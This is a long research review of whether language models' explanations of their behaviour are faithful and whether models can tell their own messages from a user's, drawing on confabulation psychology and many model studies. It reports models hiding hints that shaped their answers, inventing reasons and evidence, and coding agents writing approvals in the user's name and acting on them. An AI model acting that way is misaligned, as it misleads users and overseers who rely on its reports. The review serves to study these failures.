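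On their account, people infer a memory's origin from its features, because the memory has no label that gives it. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights, sounds and details of the setting, while memories of one's own thoughts tend to contain more traces of the mental effort that produced them. People also use general knowledge, for instance that a conversation with someone they have never met must be imaginary. *Urban Legends and Paranormal Beliefs* explains that mistakes happen when a memory has features typical of a different source, and that people may not realise they are making a judgement. Someone who has vividly rehearsed a conversation may later believe it took place, and people can come to mistake someone else's suggestion for their own idea.

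*Monitoring what is real* reports that people more often credit something they produced to an outside source than the reverse, however the researchers presented the material and whatever the participants did with it. One possible reason is that when people retain little trace of having thought of something, it seems to have come from outside. Claude erred in the same direction when it told Dwyer "that was your message!"

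People are still fairly good at recognising their own contributions. Raye and Johnson (1980), in *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, tested students in small groups and found that they could tell their own material from someone else's more easily than they could tell apart material from two other sources.

Two findings suggest when people are most likely to misremember where a memory came from. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found that people were more likely to believe they had seen an imagined object if it resembled, or was related to, something they really had seen. The more such objects they had seen, the more errors they made. Johnson, Taylor and Raye found in *Fact and fantasy* (1977) that the more often people had recalled an item, the more often they thought the experimenters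 had shown it. If models made mistakes in the same way, they would be more likely to invent a request that resembled a real one. The H100 report, in which Claude may have extended a real instruction, could be an example.

### What carries over to a model

Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders can be applied to chatbots almost unchanged. A researcher can test whether an assistant has special knowledge of why it cut a paragraph by giving the same transcript to a different model and asking why the first one cut it. If the second model's answers are just as accurate, the first model's explanation is not evidence of introspection, even if it is correct. The test is easier to run on models than on people because a second model can receive exactly the same text.

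The human findings also give reason to expect plausible explanations from a system that has no access to the causes of its behaviour. Language models learn from text that includes many explanations of behaviour. A model could learn which reasons usually go with which actions and give them fluently, as the shoppers did. This would explain why the reasons sound sensible, but not why a chatbot would point to the user, since most people in these experiments mentioned the stockings, the detergent or themselves.

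Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A shopper may deny the effect of position out of embarrassment, and these experiments don't show that a chatbot has a similar motive. Even Nisbett and Wilson accept that people have some private knowledge, such as what they were paying attention to and what they planned to do. A model may have something comparable in its internal activations, but experiments on people can't establish that.

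The largest difference between a person and a chatbot is that the chatbot often has the whole conversation in front of it, including role tags. A person who explains a decision has to rely on memory, which fades, and Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people fill the gaps with events that fit their theories. The model doesn't need to reconstruct what the user asked for unless the harness has shortened the history or mislabelled a passage. Wrongly claiming "You asked me to leave out the career break" is therefore a stranger mistake for a chatbot than for a person, and forgetting is a poor explanation for it. One possible cause is that models can judge who wrote a text by how it sounds despite the tags, as Ye and colleagues found, much as people judge where a memory came from by its features.

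But a complete record of the words doesn't show which of them mattered. The students who named Tide could recall the word pair that influenced them, yet they still gave their mothers as the reason. An assistant with the full conversation is in a similar position when the applicant asks about the missing paragraph.

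## How well do models' stated reasons match the causes of their answers?

Researchers can put a number on a counterfactual test by running the model many times with the cited reason in place and many times without it:

effect of the reason = P(behaviour | context with the reason) − P(behaviour | context without it)

An effect close to 1 means the behaviour nearly always occurs when the reason is present and almost never when it is absent. An effect close to 0 means the model would have done the same thing without the reason.

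Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran this test on a mistake by Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. When asked to explain an animation script, Gemma misdescribed the function randomNum(max, min). Given 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually answered 2 to 9. An AI agent investigating the mistake suspected that the names "max" and "min" had misled Gemma. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 runs with the original names, but in only 1 of 30 when they were changed to "a" and "b". The effect is 26/30 − 1/30, or about 0.83, so the names were a major cause. The explanation came from the investigating agent, but the test would work the same way if Gemma had offered it.

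Suppose the assistant says it cut the paragraph about the career break from the cover letter to keep the letter to one page. In reruns, it drops the paragraph 24 out of 30 times with the page limit and 22 out of 30 without it. The effect is about 0.07, which could easily be chance with so few runs, so the page limit is a poor explanation even though the applicant did ask for one page.

Removing or changing one part of a prompt often changes something else too. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a prompt included an expert's supposed opinion about which option was correct. Switching the opinion to another option also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer that the model had to explain, so the design could not separate the two effects. A small edit to a prompt can also change behaviour for no apparent reason, such as turning a story's heroine from Sarah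 into Anna. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out such cases. They also counted an edit as making a difference only if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference only if it moved the rate by 15 or less.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) extends the comparison from one reason to every relevant concept in a question. It compares each concept's measured effect on the answer with how often the model's explanations cite it. Faithful explanations often cite concepts with large effects and seldom cite those with negligible ones. An unfaithful explanation can therefore omit a concept that mattered or cite one that didn't, and researchers have studied omissions far more.

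### Hints that models use but don't mention

Researchers usually study omissions by adding a known influence to the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues added features to prompts that pushed models towards a particular answer, such as a suggestion from the user. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought didn't mention the added features. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran similar tests on reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought, and found that these models also often used a hint without disclosing it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts cases in which a reasoning model denied seeing a hint that it used in its answer, writing "I don't see any hints in this question."

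*Lie to Me* (2026) reuses six types of hint from Anthropic's study. One cites a Stanford professor who favours a particular option, and another puts the supposed answer in a block of metadata. A third falsely tells the model that it chose that option in an earlier conversation. For any given question, all six hints point to the same wrong answer, so a difference between hints can't be due to one wrong answer being more tempting than another.

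How often a model appears to admit using a hint depends on whether researchers check its reasoning or its answer. Among cases in which a hint had swayed an open-weight reasoning model, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that 87.8% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint but only 32.8% of the answers did. The answer mentioned the hint when the reasoning had not in just 0.5% of cases. These figures imply that the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in about 55% of cases, and in neither in about 12%. The count relied on keywords, so some of these acknowledgements may be passing mentions rather than admissions that the hint decided the answer. Still, the gap matters to users of commercial chatbots, who see the answer and at most a summary of the reasoning.

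An omission alone doesn't make an explanation false. A hint might lead a model to look harder at one option, and the argument the model then writes might settle the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends a version of this view, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. These tests also examine what a model writes before it answers, whereas the applicant asked about the missing paragraph afterwards.

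In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Without intervention, the models included Einstein in over 99% of runs. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's chain of thought telling it to leave Einstein out, for either a plausible reason (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name) or an extreme one (he was a human, and the model hated humans). Across 50 such lists, the insertion cut the share of responses that included the expected item by 56 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model and the reason. The researchers then asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein?" and counted how often the model gave the inserted reason as its own.

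| Model | Gave the extreme reason | Gave the plausible reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Qwen3-235B gave the plausible reason about four times as often as the extreme one. Both had appeared in the same place in its reasoning, so lack of access can't explain the difference. Hao and colleagues describe the models as concealing the influence, and report that internal activity associated with deception and flattery rose while the models wrote their false explanations. However, a model trained never to express hatred of humans might avoid repeating such a sentence without intending to deceive.

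The rates are probably too low for DeepSeek-R1. Hao and colleagues report one follow-up question for every run with an insertion, but DeepSeek-R1 had kept the expected item despite the insertion in 26% of the extreme runs and 44% of the plausible ones. In those runs, the question asked the model to explain an omission it hadn't made.

### Causes that nobody planted

Experiments with planted hints don't show whether models explain themselves any better in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions instead. They asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, one question at a time. A model that answers "no" to both must be wrong about one of them, and its reasoning may show how it reached those answers.

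Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no when asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, and no again when asked whether the salt flat was south of the river. Its stated reason for the first answer was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, but for the second it was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs for the first question and 126 of 200 for the second.

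Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model was much more accurate on one than on the other, and if the error matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that kind. The unfaithful share ranged from 0.04% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. These are old models, and the best of them rarely failed. The researchers acknowledge that the cause is not settled. Changing the order of a question might change which facts a model recalls, and its reasoning might then follow faithfully from those facts. However, they found traces of the lean towards yes or no in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began, which counts against this explanation.

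Karvonen and colleagues searched for the causes of models' behaviour in real user conversations and found some that the user would not see. In one case, a model invented a file name when it called a tool. The system prompt had told it to respond with "NO other text", and without that rule it pointed out that the file was missing. A user who asked why the model had made up the name would need an answer that mentioned the system prompt. The investigating agent ran 5 to 15 counterfactual experiments on each behaviour, at a total cost of about $1 to $2.

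Some causes of an answer are computations inside the model rather than passages that someone can remove. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what Claude 3.5 Haiku computed internally when it added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at roughly 92, while the other determined that the sum must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

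Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding numbers. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of the stocking shoppers, who gave reasons that anyone might have expected. The evidence comes from one sum on one small model, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. Still, the evidence is unusually direct, because the researchers could compare the explanation with a traced mechanism instead of inferring the cause from behaviour. Claude also invented a procedure here, in the sense that it described steps for which the researchers found no trace.

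### Explanations can still help predict behaviour

An explanation with gaps may be better than none. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this by having other models predict what a model would do. A predictor might see that the model had diagnosed heart disease in one patient, and then have to guess its diagnosis for a similar patient of a different age. It guessed once without the model's explanation and once with it. The researchers scored the explanations by how much of the room for improvement they filled:

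gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, they close 9 of the 30 points between 70% and 100%, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the gain ranged from 11% to about 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports similar tests in which both people and models made the predictions, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

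Explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer about 6% to 15% of the time, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men, though anyone who believed its stated principle would have predicted that it would drive on.

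The results are less encouraging for explanations requested after the model has answered. Mayne and colleagues varied whether the model gave its answer or its explanation first. An explanation that comes first can help predict the model's behaviour partly because it can shape the answer. An explanation of a letter the assistant has already finished lacks this advantage, because it can't have influenced the letter.

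Mayne and colleagues also compared models with outsiders, as Nisbett and Wilson had done with people, by replacing each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced gains that were 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, even when the outside model was stronger. They take this as evidence that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself. The two experiments tested different skills, and the second used much smaller models, so both results could be right. But even in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, an outside model's explanations provided most of the benefit.

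Models do worse when they have to estimate how much they depend on a missing piece of evidence. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested ten models that handle both text and images. They gave each model only part of the material for a question, such as a film's plot summary without its poster. The model named the film's genres and predicted what it would answer if it had both. When the researchers supplied the missing part, the typical model changed its answer for 70.1% of films. The typical model had expected to change no more than 9.6% of its answers on any of the four tasks.

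The wording of the question accounts for some of this gap. Javadov and colleagues had told the models to expect to repeat their answer if the missing material would add nothing. Without that remark, the typical prediction on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0% in the two models they retested, which was still usually too low. The models also misjudged evidence they did have. When shown both the summary and the poster, they implied that the summary alone had settled the answer for 48.8% of films, but reruns with each part on its own confirmed this for only 25.5%.

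### Leaving out a cause is different from inventing one

Most of these experiments test whether a model fails to mention something in its context, whereas the assistant in the cover letter example cites something that isn't there. A hint study would catch the assistant leaving out a real instruction, but would not record whether it also made one up. High omission rates are therefore weak evidence of how often chatbots cite requests that nobody made.

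In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), models answered factual questions after seeing a document containing a planted wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film. They gave the planted answer in 2,263 responses, and a program flagged those in which the reasoning claimed to know that answer independently. The flagged share ranged from 3.6% for DeepSeek R1 to 15.2% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. About 40% of the flags were mistaken, so the true rates are lower, perhaps 9% for Llama.

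Some of the correctly flagged responses included invented evidence. When a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, but no such village exists. Llama presented a claim from the user's document as its own finding, which is the reverse of the source misattribution in Claude's "that was your message!"

The reasoning was also a poor guide to why a model had accepted or rejected a document. Jeripity Venkata compared 71 pairs of responses in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under different instructions. With phrases such as "the document says" removed, the reasoning in these pairs was almost as similar as in pairs that reached the same answer (0.784 against 0.817, on a scale where unrelated questions scored 0.140). Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, gave the same facts about a Japanese astronomer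 in two responses, then partly accepted that he was a politician in one and rejected it in the other. The models' ratings of their own confidence were slightly more informative, since on obscure questions they were a little higher when the model had known the fact beforehand.

The clearest parallel to a made-up request comes from models that work with images. In *MIRAGE* (2026), researchers asked models about images without supplying any. The models often described a picture that would justify the answer they chose, and these descriptions looked no different from descriptions of real images. The models drew on general knowledge and clues in the question, but often presented the result as something they had seen. An assistant that says "you asked me to" may be doing much the same thing, by inventing the request that would normally prompt such an edit. The comparison is imperfect because a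 question about an image implies that there is one, while the applicant's question didn't suggest that anyone had asked for the cut.

Text in the context can also, on its own, change what a model reports about itself. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models an impossible task and had them rate their own strain from 1 to 7 at every step. One tool claimed to clear "internal buffers" and restore equilibrium, but did nothing to the task. After the models used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, more than after a neutral tool. The tool's description alone produced the drop, which persisted in two of the four models despite an explicit instruction to ignore such language. Szeider allows that the wording may have altered some real internal state that the ratings reflected. The models were also reporting a condition rather than giving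 reasons for an action, so the experiment shows how suggestible a self-report can be but doesn't show that models invent past events.

The Einstein experiment comes closest to the applicant's question, but the reasons the models invented mostly did not involve the user. The models said that Einstein overshadowed other scientists, or that they had wanted a diversity of fields. In a smaller test, Hao and colleagues moved the instruction into the user's message, and the model correctly attributed the omission to the user's request. To measure how often a chatbot falsely attributes an answer to a user's request, researchers would have to ask "why?" after conversations that contain no such request, and check every request the model cites against its full context.

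## Can models tell their own words from the user's?

To say "you asked me to" accurately, a chatbot has to tell the user's words from its own. In 2026 researchers tested language models for this ability, which psychologists call reality monitoring. Most of these tests used open-weight models, which anyone can run and inspect.

### Who supplied the word?

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a task that psychologists use with people. A user message gives the model either two words, the second of which it has to copy, or one word and a blank that it has to fill in. The model later has to say whether the second word was "external" (supplied by the message) or "internal" (its own). The study tested four versions of Google's Gemma 3 and two of Meta's Llama models.

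In one experiment, the question came either in the same exchange as the word or two messages later. All six models identified their own words every time, but most of them leaned towards answering "internal", and a model that always gave that answer would also get a perfect score on its own words. Their results on the user's words varied much more. When the question came in a separate message, Llama 3.3 70B was right every time, but the smallest Gemma was right only 47.9% of the time.

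Many of the mistakes began before the question about the source, when models wrote a different word instead of copying the user's. It was then unclear what the right answer was. When models copied the word correctly, they usually identified its source correctly too. The smallest Gemma was again the exception. Even when it copied the word correctly, it did barely better than chance if the question came in a separate message.

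The other experiment delayed the questions about sources until the model had worked through 10 or 20 pairs, and each question showed only the first word of a pair. Without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 76.34% of the user's words but only 38.46% of their own. They credited more than 60% of their own words to the user, and people show the same bias in such tasks.

The earlier exchanges were still part of the conversation, but the model's replies contained the second word of every pair, including the ones it had copied, so it couldn't just check whether the word appeared under its own role tag. It had to find the right pair and see whether the user's message had a blank in it. A coding agent checking whether the user approved a deployment has a simpler job, since a real approval appears in one message under one tag. The results may therefore understate how well models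 would do this in an ordinary chat. Ranjan and colleagues also left the maximum context length at the default of the software that ran the models, so the model would have lost part of any conversation longer than that.

### Poor discrimination or a preferred answer?

A model can score badly on its own words because it can't tell the two sources apart, or because it prefers to answer "external" when in doubt. Signal detection theory separates these. Ranjan and colleagues count it as a hit when a model correctly calls its own word "internal", and as a false alarm when it calls the user's word "internal". With the pooled results from the delayed test:

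hit rate H = 0.3846

false-alarm rate F = 1 − 0.7634 = 0.2366

The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve. It is 0 for a rate of one half and negative for anything lower. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two positions, and bias, written c, depends on where their midpoint lies:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = −0.293 − (−0.717) ≈ 0.42

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ × (−0.293 − 0.717) ≈ 0.51

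A sensitivity of 0 means the model can't tell the sources apart. At 0.42, a model with no preference for either answer would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A positive c means a preference for "external", here meaning the user. The models also showed this preference in their raw answers, choosing "external" about 69% of the time although only half the words came from the user.

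However, these figures average six quite different models. When Ranjan and colleagues calculated sensitivity separately for each conversation, most models came out near 0. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 2.01 with 10 pairs and 1.62 with 20. An unbiased model with those scores would be right about 84% and 79% of the time. One version of Gemma 3 27B got all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 conversations, because it strongly favoured the answer "external". That preference would give it a high score on the user's words even if it couldn't tell where any word came from. The pooled 0.42 therefore describes neither Llama, which could tell the sources apart fairly well, nor most of the models, which could hardly do so at all.

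The researchers also told the models after each answer whether it was right. On average this evened out the scores, to about 57% for both kinds of word, but the effect differed greatly between models. The smallest Gemma started giving the wrong answer more often than the right one, with a sensitivity of −0.95 in the shorter conversations. Llama 3.3 70B's sensitivity improved to 2.28, but its confidence ratings became worse than chance at indicating which answers were correct. Even without feedback, the models were on average hardly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so a chatbot that sounds sure a word was the user's may be no more likely to be right.

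### The same message under different role tags

The word-pair task combines several skills, such as finding the right pair and comparing two messages. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested only whether a model registers the role tag on a single message. The researchers put the same text into a conversation as an assistant, user or system message, and compared what happened inside 25 open-weight models from 14 developers. The texts were neutral descriptions, such as a list of entries on a ledger page, with no "I" or "you" to hint at the speaker. The researchers supplied all the texts, so in this study a model's "own" message means any message with the assistant tag.

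They describe the model's internal representation of each token in the message with an equation:

h(r) ≈ c + 1[r = A] · u + ε(r)

Here h(r) is the representation when the message has role r, and c is the part that comes from the content and is the same for every role. (This c is unrelated to the measure of bias above.) The term 1[r = A] equals 1 if the role is assistant and 0 if it is user or system, so the vector u is added only to the assistant's messages and acts as an internal mark of authorship. The last term, ε(r), covers everything else.

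If a model has a strong mark, the user and system versions of a text should be close together inside the model, with the assistant version further away. Li and colleagues measured this with a ratio of distances:

R = D(user, system) ÷ average of D(assistant, user) and D(assistant, system)

A ratio of 1 means the assistant version is no further from the other two than they are from each other. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the words "assistant", "user" and "system" start almost equally far apart, with a ratio of 0.98. But after the first layer of the network, the ratio for the message itself is 0.26, so the assistant version is nearly four times as far from the other two as they are from each other. Li and colleagues counted a model as having the mark if, at one or more layers beyond the first third of the network, the assistant version stood out most in at least 80% of the test texts. Thirteen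 of the 25 models met this standard.

The researchers then asked each model, "Who wrote the message before this question?" and offered three answers: you, the user or the system. A model counted as recognising its own messages if it chose "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either user or system messages.

| | Recognised its own messages | Did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
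| Had the mark | 7 models | 6 models |
| Did not have the mark | 0 models | 12 models |

If recognition were unrelated to the mark, the chance that all seven models would be among the thirteen with the mark would be about 0.4%. A model seems to need the mark to recognise its own messages, but having it isn't enough.

The standard for recognition was also low. Of the seven models that met it, three claimed fewer than half of their own messages. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b claimed 97% of the assistant messages and none of the others, but LG's EXAONE-4.0.1-32B claimed only 17% of the assistant messages and at most 5% of the others.

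Small changes to the conversation also affected recognition. In the main test the message came first, which is unusual for an assistant message. When it followed a request from the user, five of 17 models recognised their own messages. One was Google's Gemma-4-31B, which had shown neither the mark nor recognition in the main test. Formatting also affected Qwen3.8-27B, whose standard format puts an empty reasoning block before the assistant's earlier messages. Without this block, the model answered "you" for only 10% of those messages, down from 79%. It still answered "you" for 63% of them if it could reason first. A harness that formats old replies in a slightly unusual way might therefore cause a model to fail to recognise them as its own, even if every role tag is correct.

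Li and colleagues don't know for certain where the mark comes from. Two earlier Qwen models with the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B don't have it, so architecture alone can't be the reason. Across the models, neither recognition nor the mark was related to scores on a test of graduate-level science. The researchers suspect that training models as agents produces the mark, since an agent has to keep its own records separate from everything else in its context. To test this, they suggest comparing versions of a model from before and after such training.

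### Removing and adding the mark

To find out whether the mark causes recognition, Li and colleagues edited it directly in six models. They tested one model both with and without reasoning, for a total of seven tests. At each layer, they found the eight directions in which the assistant and user versions of a text differed most. They then replaced an assistant message's values along those directions with the values from the user version, leaving the rest of the representation unchanged. In all seven tests, the models then answered "you" for at most 7% of their own messages.

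The reverse edit, which gave a user message the assistant's values, made models claim messages with the user's tag as their own, though the size of the effect varied. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B went from claiming about 4% of user messages to about half, while GLM-5.3-Flash hardly changed. Editing eight random directions had much less effect than removing the mark. The models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two numbers, so the edits hadn't simply damaged them.

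The mark also affected what the models did. In a guessing game, either the assistant or the user announced having chosen a secret number. Without being asked who had written the announcement, the model had to reply "Go ahead" if it was the assistant's or guess the number if it was the user's. Without edits, gpt-oss-120b played the correct role, but when the researchers removed the mark from its own announcement, in every game it stopped acting as the player with the secret. Adding the mark to a user's announcement made the smaller gpt-oss-20b take over the user's role in up to 72% more of the games. Some edits had no effect on some models, but none had the opposite of the expected effect.

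This is relevant to the coding agents that wrote approvals in the user's name and then acted on them. If one internal signal affects both what a model does and what it says about who wrote a message, a fault in that signal could cause both an unauthorised action and a false explanation of it. The experiments make this more plausible, but they don't show that it happened in any of those sessions.

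The mark also follows the tag, so if a harness has stored an invented approval under "user", even a model with a perfect mark will attribute it to the user. Ye and colleagues found that models also judge the speaker by how a text sounds. Li and colleagues removed this influence by choosing neutral texts, so their experiment doesn't show whether Claude would follow the tag or the style in a case like Dwyer's session, where the line "Please deploy" sounded like a user but may well have been in the assistant's turn.

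### When two models share a memory

Some newer systems link models without using text. One model directly reads another's key-value cache, which stores the activations from text the second model has already processed. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) tested whether the first model can still tell which information is its own.

Xu asked two copies of the same model to choose a delivery service and gave each a card of instructions. One card might say to prioritise speed and the other reliability, and only the first copy's card mentioned a surcharge on Thursdays. Xu then let the second copy, the receiver, read the first copy's cache. The receiver could always state the surcharge, so the information had reached it. But when Xu asked which priority it had been given at the start, it named its partner's in about 49% of answers. This happened in both models tested, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and never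 happened when the receiver couldn't read the cache. The receiver did about as badly as a model that ignored which priority was whose, even though the cached text included the partner's name.

In one example, the link also changed the receiver's explanation of its own decision. Qwen had chosen a plan called Oak and written that it did so because Oak was the most reliable. Xu then connected the partner's cache at double its normal weight and asked Qwen to reflect on its choice. Qwen replied that it had chosen a different plan, Sage, because Sage was the fastest, even though its earlier note was still in its context. The cause of this false explanation is known, which is rare, but the reason Qwen gave came from another model, not from a user.

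The position of the partner's cache made a large difference for Qwen. The cache originally occupied the same token positions as the receiver's own context. When Xu moved it in front of that context, Qwen gave its partner's priority as its own in only 5% of answers, but Llama still did so in 43%. Qwen had mostly stopped using the partner's priority in any answer, rather than learned whose it was. When Xu asked for the partner's priority, Qwen was right in only 12.8% of answers, down from 17.3% before the move.

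Asking the receiver about the link didn't help either. With the partner's cache connected at double weight, Qwen answered in 96% of cases that someone had inserted another participant's memory into its own. It gave the same answer in 94% of cases when the inserted memory was a copy of its own, so it could apparently detect an insertion but not tell whose memory it was.

Sending the partner's thoughts as an ordinary text message worked much better. When the message carried the partner's name, neither model presented the partner's priority as its own. Without the name, Llama still never did, but Qwen did in 14.6% of answers. Most chatbots receive text, so these results are more relevant to them. The receiver's mistake is also the opposite of "you asked me to", because it presents someone else's instruction as its own. Xu's experiment is therefore mainly a warning about systems that share caches,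 and does little to explain the false reasons users have reported so far.

### Do the results apply to commercial assistants?

None of the three studies tested a Claude model, although Claude accounts for most of the recorded cases. Li and colleagues could measure and edit the mark only because they had the models' weights. Of the models tested, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were probably the closest to a commercial assistant. They recognized 78% and 97% of their own messages as their own and never mistook the user's messages for theirs. This is a reason to doubt that large developers' models are generally as confused as the small Gemma models in the word-pair test, but it doesn't show how Claude or ChatGPT would do in a session with hundreds of messages.

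*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that commercial models treat the same words differently depending on the role tag. The researchers put a wrong calculation into a model's earlier reasoning and asked the model to check the work. In another condition, they also repeated the calculation word for word in a user message. With the repetition, GPT-4o explicitly rejected the mistake in 90% of cases, up from 40%, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 93%, up from 53%. The increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was only about 7 points, which could easily be chance with 30 problems.

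Part of the improvement may have come from the mistake appearing twice, since it appeared only once in the comparison condition. Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the tag from the effect of setting the text apart, but only on an open model, where they found that both contributed. A model that responds differently to a user's message may still be unable to report correctly, many messages later, who wrote it.

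Li and colleagues point out that their behavioural tests could also be used on commercial models, because asking a model who wrote a message doesn't require access to its weights. A more realistic version would use logs from real coding sessions, including some in which the assistant had written an approval itself. The question would need neutral wording so that the model couldn't simply agree with the user.

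Commercial models might also recognise their own writing from its style, without any tags. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether models can do this. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to pick which of the ten had written a text. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as guessing. GPT-5 almost never said that a text was its own, even when it was.

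Newer models are far better at a related task, identifying which company's model wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. The texts were short stories, news articles and opinion pieces, which contain plenty of clues. But an invented message such as "Yes, please commit" has only three words, and they are words a user would choose. A model judging by style would probably attribute it to the user.

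## Will a model justify an answer it did not give?

One way to find out is to tell a model that it gave a different answer from the one it gave, then ask for its reasons. Wu (2026) did this with fifteen language models in *Aligning to Illusions*, after testing 50 people with the choice-blindness method that Johansson and colleagues had used with photographs of faces.

The 50 people compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one in each. For half of the pairs, a new page then showed a single answer, supposedly the one they had chosen, and asked them to justify it. On four of these pages, Wu showed the rejected answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one." People missed 91% of the 200 swaps, about the same as the 87% in the face experiment, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

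One pair of answers explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the answer that traced the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised that answer's "specific and accurate information" and cited the claim about brightness.

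The 91% may overstate how often people missed the swap, because Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person wrote that this wasn't the answer they had picked. Nine people who never objected later described the trick in a questionnaire. Some justifications also fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, as some had in the face experiment.

### What models do with a false report of their choice

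Wu gave each model 200 pairs of answers, and the model chose one from each pair and explained why. Wu then sent a friendly follow-up that named the other answer as the model's choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked what made it stronger. Nine of the fifteen models accepted the error in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false reports about which response it had chosen. In an example where it was fooled, it first chose Response B for steering the conversation towards a solution and called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". When Wu told the model it had chosen A, it wrote that A answered the user's request directly and that B was a confusing tangent.

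The models had an easier task than the people, who couldn't go back to check. A model's first reply was still in its context, so it could catch the error by reading. To see how much the written reasons helped, Wu had the models answer the first question with only a letter. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted answers it hadn't given 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also did significantly worse, one improved, and six remained nearly perfect.

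Wu concludes that some models catch the error by comparing the follow-up with their earlier text, not by monitoring themselves. But DeepSeek-R1 often missed the error even though the letter of its choice was still in the context, which was enough to catch it. It may have treated the follow-up as a request to argue for Response A, which is easier to accept when it hasn't just argued for B. The applicant's assistant could be in a similar position if it cut the paragraph about the career break without writing down why. If the applicant asked, "Why did you think the career break would look bad?", the assistant might defend a judgement it had never made.

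Models that caught a false report still gave way to an opinion. In another condition, Wu correctly named the model's choice but called the other answer much better and suggested that the model reconsider. Among the thirteen models that Wu tested properly in this condition, the median model switched 91.4% of the time.

### Can a model tell when someone has changed its answer?

Someone can also alter the model's answer itself with a prefill, which is text placed in the assistant's turn so that it appears to be the model's own. Safety researchers use prefills to test, for example, whether a model will continue a harmful plan it seems to have started. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise prefills.

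The researchers collected harmless questions, such as whether the model preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven wordings of the question. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite preference, let the model continue, and asked whether any of its earlier text had been inserted. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged its own unaltered text. With more explicit prompting, it recognised 95% of those placed in its reasoning.

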